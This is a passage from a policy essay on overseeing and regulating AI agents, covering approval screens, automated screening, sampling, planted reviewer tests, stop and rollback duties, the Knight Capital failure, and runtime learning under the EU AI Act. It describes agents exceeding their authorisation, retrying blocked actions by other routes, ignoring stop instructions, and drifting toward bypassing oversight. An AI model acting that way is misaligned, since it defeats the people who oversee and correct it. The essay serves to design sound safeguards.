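The simplest way is to ask for approval less often. Suppose the firm lets its agents take the 90% of actions it rates safest on their own, within caps, and sends the remaining 2,000 requests to reviewers who have two minutes for each. If those 2,000 include 18 of the 20 harmful requests, and the extra time raises the catch rate to 80%, about six harmful actions pass each day instead of eight, for less than half the work. But if the sorting were worse and those 2,000 included only ten of the harmful requests, 12 would pass.

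Firms can also ask people to approve larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The rejections show that people read the plans, but not that they are good at spotting danger in them, since some rejections must be matters of taste. A buyer who reviews "replace all 200 chairs on the third floor, from one supplier, for up to $45,000" is in a better position to object than one who sees five separate orders. But an agent often changes its plan as it works, so the approval should lapse if the agent changes the supplier or purpose or exceeds the approved amount.

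Each approval request should state what the action will do and whether anyone can undo it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. For a purchase, it should also show similar recent orders, which would have exposed the duplicate orders.

A "don't ask again" button is a riskier way to reduce approval requests. About 43% of Claude Code's command-line users have created rules that let the agent run general programming tools such as Python without asking, which in practice allows nearly any command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found a permission granted in advance may not fit a later context. Standing permissions should therefore be narrow and expire.

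### Automated screening

Software can also check every request and send only the suspicious ones to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second model judges each risky action before it happens. In tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised.

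At those rates, screening the firm's 20,000 requests would flag about 80 harmless ones and 17 of the 20 harmful ones. Two people could spend ten minutes on each flagged request. Their work would also be more rewarding, because about one in six of the requests they reviewed would be harmful, instead of one in 1,000. If they caught 90% of the flagged harmful requests, about five harmful requests a day would still get through, including the three or so that the software never flagged.

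Those error rates come from coding and may not carry over to purchasing. The 17% is also uncertain, since with a sample of 52 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In data from real use, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of sessions with automated checks and 6.3% of those with manual approval. But it looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

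A drafter should specify what the screening software may read. Anthropic's version reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't read the results of earlier tool calls, where an outsider may have planted instructions. For a purchasing agent, this second restriction means the software can't read suppliers' quotes, so it can't tell whether the agent chose a bad one. A separate check could compare the price with past orders.

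In most of the errors that Anthropic examined, the software correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Approvals for dangerous actions should therefore name the action.

In Anthropic's experiment, having a person review every request as a backup to the software would have helped very little. The software missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. People might do better with fewer requests to review, which is a reason to give them only the flagged and most consequential ones. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

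An agent may also look for another way to do the same thing after a refusal. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A rule could require something similar, since repeated attempts to get around a refusal are a warning sign even if each one fails.

### Sampling and monitoring

With sampling, the agent acts first and a person checks some of its actions afterward. If the firm checks a random 5% of the agent's 20,000 daily actions, reviewers see 1,000 a day, about one of them harmful. Sampling prevents almost no harm directly, so it suits only actions that the firm can undo. Nannini and colleagues likewise consider after-the-fact review insufficient for high-risk systems when an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk.

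Sampling is much better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. If an agent places the same order thirty times and each order has a 5% chance of selection, there is a 79% chance that at least one reaches a reviewer. A firm can improve on this by sampling new suppliers and unusual amounts more heavily, while keeping part of the sample random to catch unexpected problems.

The reviewer should check a sample of whole tasks as well as single actions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent measured one fly and used it to represent all the others. Its answer was still within the accepted range because that fly happened to be close to the average. A reviewer could have noticed the error only by looking at how the agent reached its answer.

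Such checks are slow. In another case that Passi and Singh discuss, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question, producing a 7,230-word log. Reading it at an ordinary speed would take half an hour.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to assess agents while they run, because neither testing before release nor checking outputs catches enough errors. People can't realistically do this by watching a scrolling log, so Passi and Singh recommend showing the few signs that reveal a problem in time to act on it. One laboratory researcher, for instance, plotted the movements of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, the analysis was wrong. A purchasing department could plot orders against employees' requests, so that thirty orders from one request would stand out without anyone reading them.

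The table compares these options for the 500-agent firm under the assumptions above. The catch rates of 60%, 80% and 90% are invented, so the comparison is only as reliable as they are.

| Arrangement | Requests people review each day | Hours of work | Harmful actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything for 30 seconds, catch 60% | 20,000 | 167 | 8 |
| The same, at the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment | 20,000 | 167 | 17 |
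| Review the riskiest tenth for two minutes, catch 80% | 2,000 | 67 | 6 |
| Screen everything, review flagged requests for ten minutes, catch 90% | 97 | 16 | 5 |
| Check a random 5% afterward for two minutes | 1,000 | 33 | 20 |

### Planted test cases

A firm can replace the invented catch rates with measured ones by copying Anthropic's experiment. It would insert fake harmful requests among the real ones, ensure that approving them has no effect, and count how many its reviewers refuse. With 100 tests and a true catch rate of 60%, the measured rate would usually be within ten percentage points of the true one. Over a month of 20 working days, the tests would make up one in every 4,000 requests.

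Some of the tests should be unusual but harmless, or a reviewer could score perfectly by refusing everything unusual. The harmful ones should resemble real incidents and vary in form, because reviewers will soon learn to recognise a standard fake. A good score shows only that reviewers catch the kinds of problem the tests include.

Tests can also show whether redesigning an approval screen would help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained identical facts, but one listed the agent's past actions in time order and the other linked them to their combined consequences. Comparing these two screens separates the effect of layout from the effect of information. A provider could run the same kind of test before selling an approval screen to thousands of firms.

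### Holding only the steps in dispute

Reviewers are under more pressure to hurry when a pending request stops all of an agent's work. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software track which planned steps depend on one another and hold only those that need the output of the disputed action, while the agent continues with the rest. Once the reviewer decides, the software reassesses the held steps against current conditions before carrying them out.

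If a buyer questions the choice of chair supplier, for example, the agent would hold the order and the delivery booking but keep collecting quotes for printer paper. The buyer could then spend an hour deciding without delaying anything else.

The weakness is in deciding what counts as dependent. Nannini and colleagues refer to a direct dependency on data, so an order for desks from a different supplier would go ahead because it needs no data from the chair order. But if the buyer is questioning the chairs because the firm has cancelled its office move, the desks are a mistake too. The hold should also cover steps that rest on the same request or the same disputed assumption.

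### A minimum schedule for oversight

None of these methods helps if the firm stops using them after a few months. Hacker and Holweg propose a mandatory oversight protocol for autonomous agents in high-risk uses. It would set minimum review intervals, specify what the reviews must cover, and require structured records of the results. They would add it to the deployer's duties in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which sets no such intervals. They accept that people may be unable to monitor an agent in real time when it makes fast decisions on many tasks at once, and expect that software will have to do part of the monitoring.

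A fixed review interval would prevent a deployer from appointing an overseer who never checks the agent's work. Time alone is a poor measure, though, because an agent can do a lot of damage between weekly reviews. A better rule would require a review every seven days, 200 actions or $50,000 of spending, whichever comes first. The spending trigger would have prompted a review during the run of duplicate chair orders, although the current proposal would not cover purchasing.

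*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that if a system records only whether the reviewer accepted or rejected something, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer actually checked it. So the protocol should require deployers to record test results alongside the reviews.

### The reviewer as the person to blame

A serious objection to all approval requirements is that they give the firm someone to blame. Passi and Singh say that users of agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Nannini and colleagues cite a similar warning by the legal scholar Fink that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically prevent. The firm could easily discipline the employee who approved the nineteenth chair order, although nothing on the screen showed the previous eighteen.

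Passi and Singh make the usual recommendation that deployers assign oversight only to reviewers with enough time, training, authority and expertise. All four would help to some extent, but some deserve more weight than others.

Training is useful when reviewers don't know what evidence to look for, as in *Looks Fine to Me*. It can't supply information that the screen leaves out, and a trained reviewer with 960 requests a day will still tire. Workload limits address fatigue more directly, and an inspector can check them. But the right limit depends on the task, so a legislator would struggle to set one limit for everyone. A firm could find its own by testing reviewers at different workloads and seeing where the catch rate falls.

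McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that the law calls for a person who can override the system, but that workplaces penalise such people. Even with formal authority to refuse, a reviewer has little real power to do so if their manager counts completed approvals per hour. Such pressure can also lead reviewers to hand the work to another AI system. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

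These measures make it fairer to hold reviewers responsible for carelessness. Reviewers still can't catch everything, so the firm should remain liable for what its agent does even if an employee approved it. This liability also gives the firm an incentive to improve review, since it decides how many reviewers to hire and what they see.

### Wording for a duty

Green proposes that government agencies should have to show evidence that a form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it, and then submit that evidence to public review. Public review would be excessive for a firm's chair orders, but the demand for evidence carries over well. A duty on deployers might read:

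> A deployer may count human review as a safeguard for a type of action only if it has measured, within the past [three] months, what share of harmful requests its reviewers stop. It must measure this by mixing realistic, unannounced test requests that cannot take effect into ordinary requests at ordinary workloads. The tests must include unusual but harmless requests. If reviewers stop fewer than [80]% of the harmful test requests, or refuse more than [10]% of the harmless ones, the deployer must correct the cause. Until reviewers pass a new test, it must prevent the agent from taking that type of action or cap the possible loss at [amount]. The deployer must give reviewers the training, information and time they need, and the authority to refuse. It may not penalise a reviewer for refusing in good faith, or for approving a harmful action when the information provided did not reveal the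 harm.

A firm could meet this duty in any way it chose, such as hiring more reviewers, screening requests first or redesigning the approval screen, and would have good reason to pick the cheapest. The required share of harmful requests caught should rise above 80% as the potential harm grows, because letting one in five through is tolerable for office furniture but not for contracts that could bankrupt the firm.

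Firms will be tempted to write easy tests. A regulator could publish part of a test set based on reported incidents, keep the rest secret, and replace the set regularly. The regulator could also run its own tests during an inspection, which would be harder to prepare for than a request for paperwork.

Small firms would find the duty hardest to meet. A company whose one agent makes 40 requests a week can't hide 100 tests among them, and with only ten tests the measured catch rate could easily be off by 25 percentage points. The provider is better placed to run these tests because it can try its approval screen on staff from many customers and publish the highest workload at which they still catch most problems. A small deployer could then comply by staying within that workload.

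## Requiring that agents can be stopped and their actions undone

Reviewers will miss some harmful actions, so a firm also needs a way to stop an agent that has gone wrong and repair the damage. Lawmakers tend to ask for a single device, such as the "stop" button in the EU AI Act or the switch in the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that these terms make a question of authority look like an engineering question. A law also has to settle who may stop what, on what evidence, and when the system may start again.

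### Four powers

Suppose an employee notices that the purchasing agent is ordering the same chairs over and over. Someone could pause the agent, revoke its credentials (the logins and keys it uses), stop every copy of it, or reverse the orders. Different people have the power to take these steps, and no single step fully solves the problem.

| Power | Who can use it | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
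| Pause one agent | The deployer, or the provider if it hosts the agent | Orders already sent, and sub-agents that run separately |
| Revoke its credentials | Whoever issued them, such as the firm's IT staff, the bank or a supplier | Orders already accepted, and access through other logins |
| Stop every copy | The company that hosts the model or agent, sometimes on a government's order | Orders already sent, and copies on other people's computers |
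| Reverse its actions | Usually the outsider that carried them out, such as the supplier or bank | Anything irreversible, and an agent that may do it again |

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. They found none for four others that can run autonomously. Some business platforms only let a firm stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A manager with 500 agents at work will hesitate to do that over a minor problem with one of them, so a rule should require a way to pause each agent separately.

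Revoking credentials works even on an agent that ignores an instruction to stop, because the bank's or supplier's software refuses its requests. Outsiders may also be the first to notice a problem. As Perez points out, Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A duty placed only on an agent's owner fails when the owner doesn't know its agent is the cause.

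Stopping every copy of a model is much blunter, because it also halts every well-behaved agent built on that model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July. Nobody can stop every copy of a model if the public can download its weights.

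Few laws require that AI agents can be stopped or their actions undone. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and other governance documents and found binding stop requirements in seven. Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Many of those incidents involved deepfakes or fraud, where usually nobody had the legal authority to stop the system. When the incidents involved agentic systems, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them.

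### What continues after a stop

Once the purchasing agent's tool call reaches the bank, the bank's software makes the payment whether or not the agent is still running. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent has accumulated from the changes it has made in the world. Software can always roll back the information by cutting the text the model reads, but it can roll back the changes only partly, depending on the action.

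A sub-agent may also carry on. If it runs as a separate program with its own login, pausing the main agent only removes the recipient of its results. (Rules on delegation have to settle how revocation passes down the chain.)

Restarting an agent can do new damage. Suppose the firm pauses the agent after it orders forty chairs but before the supplier confirms. If the agent sends the order again when it restarts, the firm may get eighty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* contrasts this "blind retry" with reconciliation, where the agent treats the order as uncertain until the supplier's records show whether it was received.

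Restoring a backup carries the same danger, because this morning's copy of the agent's notes doesn't include the order for chairs it placed at noon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns of duplicated actions and of used-up permissions becoming valid again. A firm should therefore keep the record of outside actions where a restore can't overwrite it, and give each order a unique number so that the supplier's software can reject a repeat.

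### How financial regulators handle the problem

Investment firms have used software to buy and sell for much longer than offices have, and regulators already require firms to limit and stop it. The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm's software to block an order before it reaches the market if its price, value or volume falls outside set limits. The software must also count how often a trading strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, switch the trading system off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With this control set at three identical orders, the purchasing agent would have stopped at 120 chairs.

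The regulation's "kill functionality" is a firm's ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all trading venues. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. ESMA (2017), the EU's financial markets regulator, has explained that the regulation doesn't require a firm to build a single button for all cancellations.

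The kill function does not affect trades that have already gone through, so the regulation also requires firms to have arrangements for managing their outstanding positions and a way to shut down without causing disorderly trading. A firm that lets clients trade through its connection must run their orders through controls that it alone sets, and must be able to cut them off. A payment company that serves AI agents that make purchases could have a similar duty.

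The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), mainly requires brokers to block bad orders and does not mention a kill switch. A broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital threshold, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

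### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, order-routing software failed at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Knight had been subject to the market access rule for about a year. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to old code. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and it never retested the function.

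In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When customers' orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept trading because it could not detect that the orders were complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million.

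Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one account, on a screen that lagged and didn't display the account's limit. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team tried to fix the software while it was still trading. In doing so, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

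An automatic block on new orders above a set total position would have limited the loss most. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account in question but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted position would have passed $2 million in about one second. Stopping there would have meant a proportionate loss of around $140,000, compared with about $50 million if a person had disconnected the software after five minutes. A real block would probably have had a higher limit and some overshoot, but the loss would still have been much smaller. A kill function that only cancelled unexecuted orders would have done little about the 4 million trades already made.

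The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check could have revealed the problem to someone who knew nothing about Power Peg, because the router had turned 212 incoming orders into millions of outgoing ones.

The US rule already required a block of this kind. In its own reviews, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule. Some brokers still set unreasonable thresholds or fail to consider their separate controls together, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers. In the EU, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing in February on areas where national supervisors had diverged, including pre-trade controls and testing.

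### Foreseeing the trigger and finding a safe state

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency stops and rollbacks will work well for agents. A kill switch responds to events that someone has to specify in advance, but agents often work in situations that nobody anticipated. A rollback needs a clearly defined "safe state" to return to, and there may be none after an agent has taken irreversible actions. They add that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models does not discuss emergency stops.

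Knight's experience supports the point about safe states. When Knight removed the new software, it rolled back to an earlier state that turned out to be dangerous. The point about triggers seems weaker. Nobody at Knight foresaw that Power Peg would start up, but a limit on the firm's total position would have worked anyway, because it responds to the size of the position, whatever the cause.

The purchasing agent can have similar triggers, such as total spending or the number of orders per employee request. These miss harm that they don't measure, such as the agent gradually ceasing to approach small suppliers, where no single order looks wrong and neither figure jumps. Finding a safe state is easier, because the office can usually buy nothing for a while after the agent stops. But it may still have chairs on order with no delivery slot, or an insurance policy about to lapse, so stopping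 the agent should produce a list of unfinished tasks for a person to take over.

An agent that controls the cooling pumps at a chemical plant is much harder to stop safely. If someone cuts it off mid-task, the pumps may stay at the last setting it chose while a reactor heats up. Perez notes that an abrupt stop at a process plant can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent, so trained staff have to shut the plant down in sequence. The safe state might be full cooling, a closed feed valve, and control by a simple thermostat or a person. The stop has to bring the plant to that state using equipment that works without the agent.

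Here the objection is a useful test of whether to use an agent at all. If the plant's operator can't describe a safe state and show that the plant reaches it without the agent, the agent should only recommend settings for a person to apply. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by requiring that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state", but, as Perez complains, it doesn't specify what counts as a safe state or when operation may resume.

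### Making more actions reversible

With staged execution, an agent carries out a large action in parts, and a person or a program checks each part before the next begins. A firm that needs 200 chairs could order ten, inspect them, and then order the rest. Knight had installed its new software in stages over several days, but the staging gave it no protection because no second technician reviewed the installation.

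A delay before an action becomes final gives a stop something to cancel, like the unexecuted orders in the trading rules. If an agent sends *r* orders an hour, someone stops it after *t* hours, and the software holds each order for *d* hours, the number that escape is

*r* × (*t* − *d*), or zero if *d* is at least *t*

Suppose the agent places a $9,000 chair order every ten minutes and someone stops it after two hours. Without a hold on orders, 12 orders worth $108,000 have gone out. A one-hour hold halves that, and a two-hour hold stops every order. The hold also delays legitimate orders, which is acceptable for chairs but would not work for a security agent that has to suspend a stolen account at once.

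Once an action has taken effect, it can only be offset by a second action, called a compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to a database technique called the saga, which breaks a long job into small steps and pairs each with an operation that undoes it. For example, an order would be paired with a cancellation and a payment with a refund request. The paper warns against relying on a language model to work out the recovery, because it may invent details such as the inputs for the cancellation. Programmers should therefore write the compensating actions in advance wherever they can.

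Some actions have no such pair. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sent email, and proposes sorting actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, with explicit authorisation required for the last group. A chair order with a 15% cancellation fee is partly compensable, since undoing it costs $1,350. The paper also notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others. For example, if a facilities agent has already given away the old chairs, cancelling the order would leave people without any.

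Existing research gives providers little to build on. *Always-On Agents* found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If a firm later discovers that a supplier's quote was forged, it can then find every order that relied on the quote.

### Stop drills

People may not use even a well-designed stop. Perez recounts that in February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. An employee has more reason to hesitate, because stopping the wrong agents could halt a whole department's work. Regular drills make clear who should act and reveal forgotten logins and sub-agents that keep running after a stop.

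Each drill needs a time target based on how fast the agent can do harm. If it can commit the firm to $3,000 a minute and the firm can bear a loss of $30,000, people have ten minutes from the start of the fault to the last blocked action. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, too fast for its staff to have acted in time however much they practiced. Where people can't meet the target, the rule should require an automatic block.

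The EU trading rules include tests that could be reused for agents. Firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year, and periodically check that staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. They must also test their systems with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, without affecting live trading. Tests involving the cooling pumps should not disrupt live operation either, so the plant should rehearse in a simulator or during planned maintenance.

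A duty might read:

> A deployer must be able to pause each covered agent separately, revoke its credentials and stop any sub-agents it has started, within [ten] minutes at any hour. If the agent could cause more than [amount] of harm in that time, an automatic block must limit the harm to that amount. The deployer must define a safe state for each agent and be able to put the agent into that state without its help. The deployer must name who may order a stop and who may allow a restart, and may not penalise anyone for ordering a stop in good faith. Before a restart, it must establish which outside actions took effect. It must test these arrangements every [six] months, at least once a year without warning and outside working hours, each time recording when the agent took its last outside action. A provider must supply the controls that deployers need to comply, and must be able to stop every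 copy it hosts.

The test measures the agent's last outside action because a control panel may show "paused" while a sub-agent is still sending orders. The bakery that uses an agent to reorder flour could run a simple drill: pause the agent, change the password on the supplier's website, and check that no more orders arrive.

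## Regulating agents that learn after release

A stop button helps when an agent fails visibly. The purchasing agent stopped buying from small suppliers over several months, and every order looked normal, so nobody had a reason to press the button. A rule on learning after release must set how far an agent may change before someone has to test it again, and give people a realistic way to notice the change.

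### How an agent changes through use

An agent's behaviour can change in five main ways, which differ in how easily a person can see the change and reverse it.

| What changes | What persists | Who can inspect it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information held within one session | Nothing after the session ends, unless the agent saves it | The user, if the product shows it, and the company hosting the agent | Yes, by ending the session |
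| Retrieved documents | The documents, which are stored outside the agent | Anyone with access to the files | Yes, if the firm keeps earlier versions |
| Memory kept across sessions | Notes and summaries | The deployer, if the product shows them, and the company storing them | Partly, because later notes may repeat a deleted one |
| Saved skills or instructions | Procedures, scripts and standing permissions | Usually the deployer, since most are readable files | Yes, if the firm keeps earlier versions |
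| Model weights | Changed numbers inside the network | The provider can test their effect, but nobody can simply read them | Only by restoring earlier weights, which also discards everything learned since |

Suppose a delivery of chairs arrives a week late. While the agent handles the complaint, the delay is only part of the text it is reading. If the agent saves a note about the delay, it may read that note before later orders. It could also add a line to its own ordering instructions, such as "get quotes from large suppliers first". If the provider trains the model on thousands of episodes like this one, the lesson ends up in the weights, where nobody can find and delete it.

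Runtime learning covers only lasting changes, so it excludes information that disappears when the session ends. Long sessions are a borderline case, because an agent that works for weeks in a single session can change a good deal before it ends. Retrieved documents are another borderline case. When a manager edits the expense policy, the agent follows the new policy without having learned anything, but documents that the agent writes and later retrieves work like memory.

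Nearly all agents on sale in 2026 rely on session text, and most can retrieve documents. Many, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also offer memory across sessions. Coding agents often read a file of standing instructions when they start, and many Claude Code users have saved permission rules that have a similar effect. Providers seem to update the weights in response to use less often, partly because each update gives them a new model to test. But in 2025 the coding company Cursor described retraining its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releasing new versions throughout the day.

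A rule that covered only changes to the model would therefore miss most of what agents now learn.

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. This applies to a recruitment agent, for example, but not to the purchasing agent. The assessment describes the system at one moment, so the Act uses the concept of a substantial modification to handle later changes.

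Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A system changed in this way needs a new assessment.

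There is an exemption for systems that continue to learn. As the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out, a change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed the change, and it describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That seems broad enough to cover an agent that works from its own notes. (The Digital Omnibus amended Article 43 in 2026 and the Commission's page still shows the older text, so a drafter should check the amended version before copying it.)

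To use the exemption, a provider would have to describe in advance what may change in its agent and by how much. Writing that the agent "will learn from experience" is not enough, because it specifies neither. The provider of a recruitment agent might state in its documentation, for instance, that the agent will remember each manager's preferred interview times and shortlist length, and that these preferences will not alter how it scores candidates.

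It is often hard to tell which side of the line a change falls on. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series supported by members such as Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and has it score videos, the change is probably substantial. The paper treats several milder changes as open questions:

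- The retailer retrains the model regularly on the last twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The retailer lowers the shortlist cutoff through the vendor's own settings, so the risk changes without any change to the code or training data.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version that is noticeably more or less accurate.

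Replacing an agent's model can change the effect of what the agent has already learned, even though the replacement isn't itself runtime learning. For example, a note about a supplier's late delivery in March might serve only as background under the old model but lead the agent to avoid that supplier under the new one.

The answer in each case depends heavily on what the provider wrote in its first assessment. As CERRE points out, this gives providers a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs more at the start but makes later reassessments less likely, while a narrow one shifts the cost to whoever changes the system afterward. Because providers could save money by claiming to have foreseen behaviour they never tested, an authority should check that their tests covered the whole range they claim.

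A new assessment may be less burdensome than it sounds. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, says that a provider needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor but is harder to apply to an agent, because a single added instruction can alter its behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated.

Official guidance is still limited. As of June 2026, the Commission had not issued its guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that they list changes that do and do not count, like the lists that already exist for medical software. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

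### Changes that no single assessment covers

The exemption for planned changes applies to each system separately, which can be a problem when systems depend on one another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another system monitors patients on the ward afterward and uses looser alarm thresholds for those rated low-risk. The risk system's provider then releases a planned update that makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the ward system's thresholds were set for the old scores, so the ward system may now miss patients who are getting worse.

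An assistant sold for general office work raises a different problem, because it has no conformity assessment against which to compare its later behaviour. If HR staff ask it to summarise CVs, it might save a procedure for comparing candidates and soon attach a ranking whenever CVs arrive. It would then be doing high-risk work, although nobody chose that purpose. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, but CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

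A simple fix would be to make the deployer responsible once it knows, or should know, that the agent regularly does such work. The deployer could then either stop the agent from doing that work or accept the duties that come with it. It would need to check the agent's activity fairly often, since the product's label would not show the change.

### Foreseen adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

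Nannini and colleagues divide an agent's changes into three groups for the purposes of Article 3(23). One is foreseen adaptation, which includes choosing tools from a documented list, learning within a session and retrieving documents. It isn't a substantial modification if the provider anticipated, tested and documented it. Another is continued learning, which means updating the weights from use, for example by fine-tuning on users' conversations. Any resulting change in behaviour may be a substantial modification unless the provider planned and tested for it.

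Emergent drift is the hardest kind of change to deal with. It occurs when an agent finds uses for its tools that the provider didn't anticipate, builds up memory that gradually changes its behavior, or develops ways to bypass oversight.

Memory is hard to place in this division because a provider that builds a note-taking feature foresees that the agent will take notes, but can't foresee what every customer's agent will write. It seems better to ask whether the agent still behaves within the limits the provider tested, whatever caused the change. That question is also closer to the wording of Article 3(23), which is about compliance and purpose and doesn't mention weights or memory.

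Nannini and colleagues see a deeper difficulty: EU product law treats a modification as an event. The Blue Guide's test for software depends on whether an update changed the product in an unforeseen way, whether it changed the hazard or raised the risk, and whether someone then supplied the modified product. An agent that accumulates notes has no update to examine, and nobody supplies it again.

The AI Act is clearer than the Blue Guide on supply. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment whether the modified system is distributed further or stays with its current deployer. But it remains unclear when a series of small changes counts as a modification that requires a new assessment. A drafter could set a measurable threshold, such as a doubling in the rate of out-of-scope actions since release, and treat the day the agent crosses it as the date of the modification.

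### Whether untraceable drift makes an agent unlawful

Nannini and colleagues conclude that, under current EU law, high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot be placed on the market. They reason that a provider that can't detect when an agent leaves its assessed limits can't show compliance with the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

Selling such an agent doesn't yet breach the Act's high-risk duties, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them after the April 2026 analysis was written. Article 111 also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider would no doubt argue that accumulated notes are not a change of design.

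For agents sold after those dates, the argument is much stronger. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", and a provider that can't detect drift would struggle to show that its agent does. But the argument depends largely on what "untraceable" means. A recruitment agent's rankings might vary at random, so that its provider can't explain why it ranked two candidates differently on Monday and Tuesday. The provider would still know that the agent isn't drifting through memory if it deletes that memory every night.

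A provider has a good argument that drift is harmless when outside software caps an agent's spending, because the cap works whatever the agent has learned. The same argument is poor for recruitment, because an agent that can only rank candidates could start ranking older applicants lower without taking any action the software forbids.

Nannini and colleagues are probably right about a high-risk agent that keeps memory, influences decisions about people and has neither snapshots nor monitoring. It is less certain that anyone would stop its sale. For most uses on the Annex III list, including recruitment, the European Commission's text lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so an employee of the company selling the agent would be the first to judge whether its drift is traceable.

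### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) has a separate rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Providers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable mitigation.

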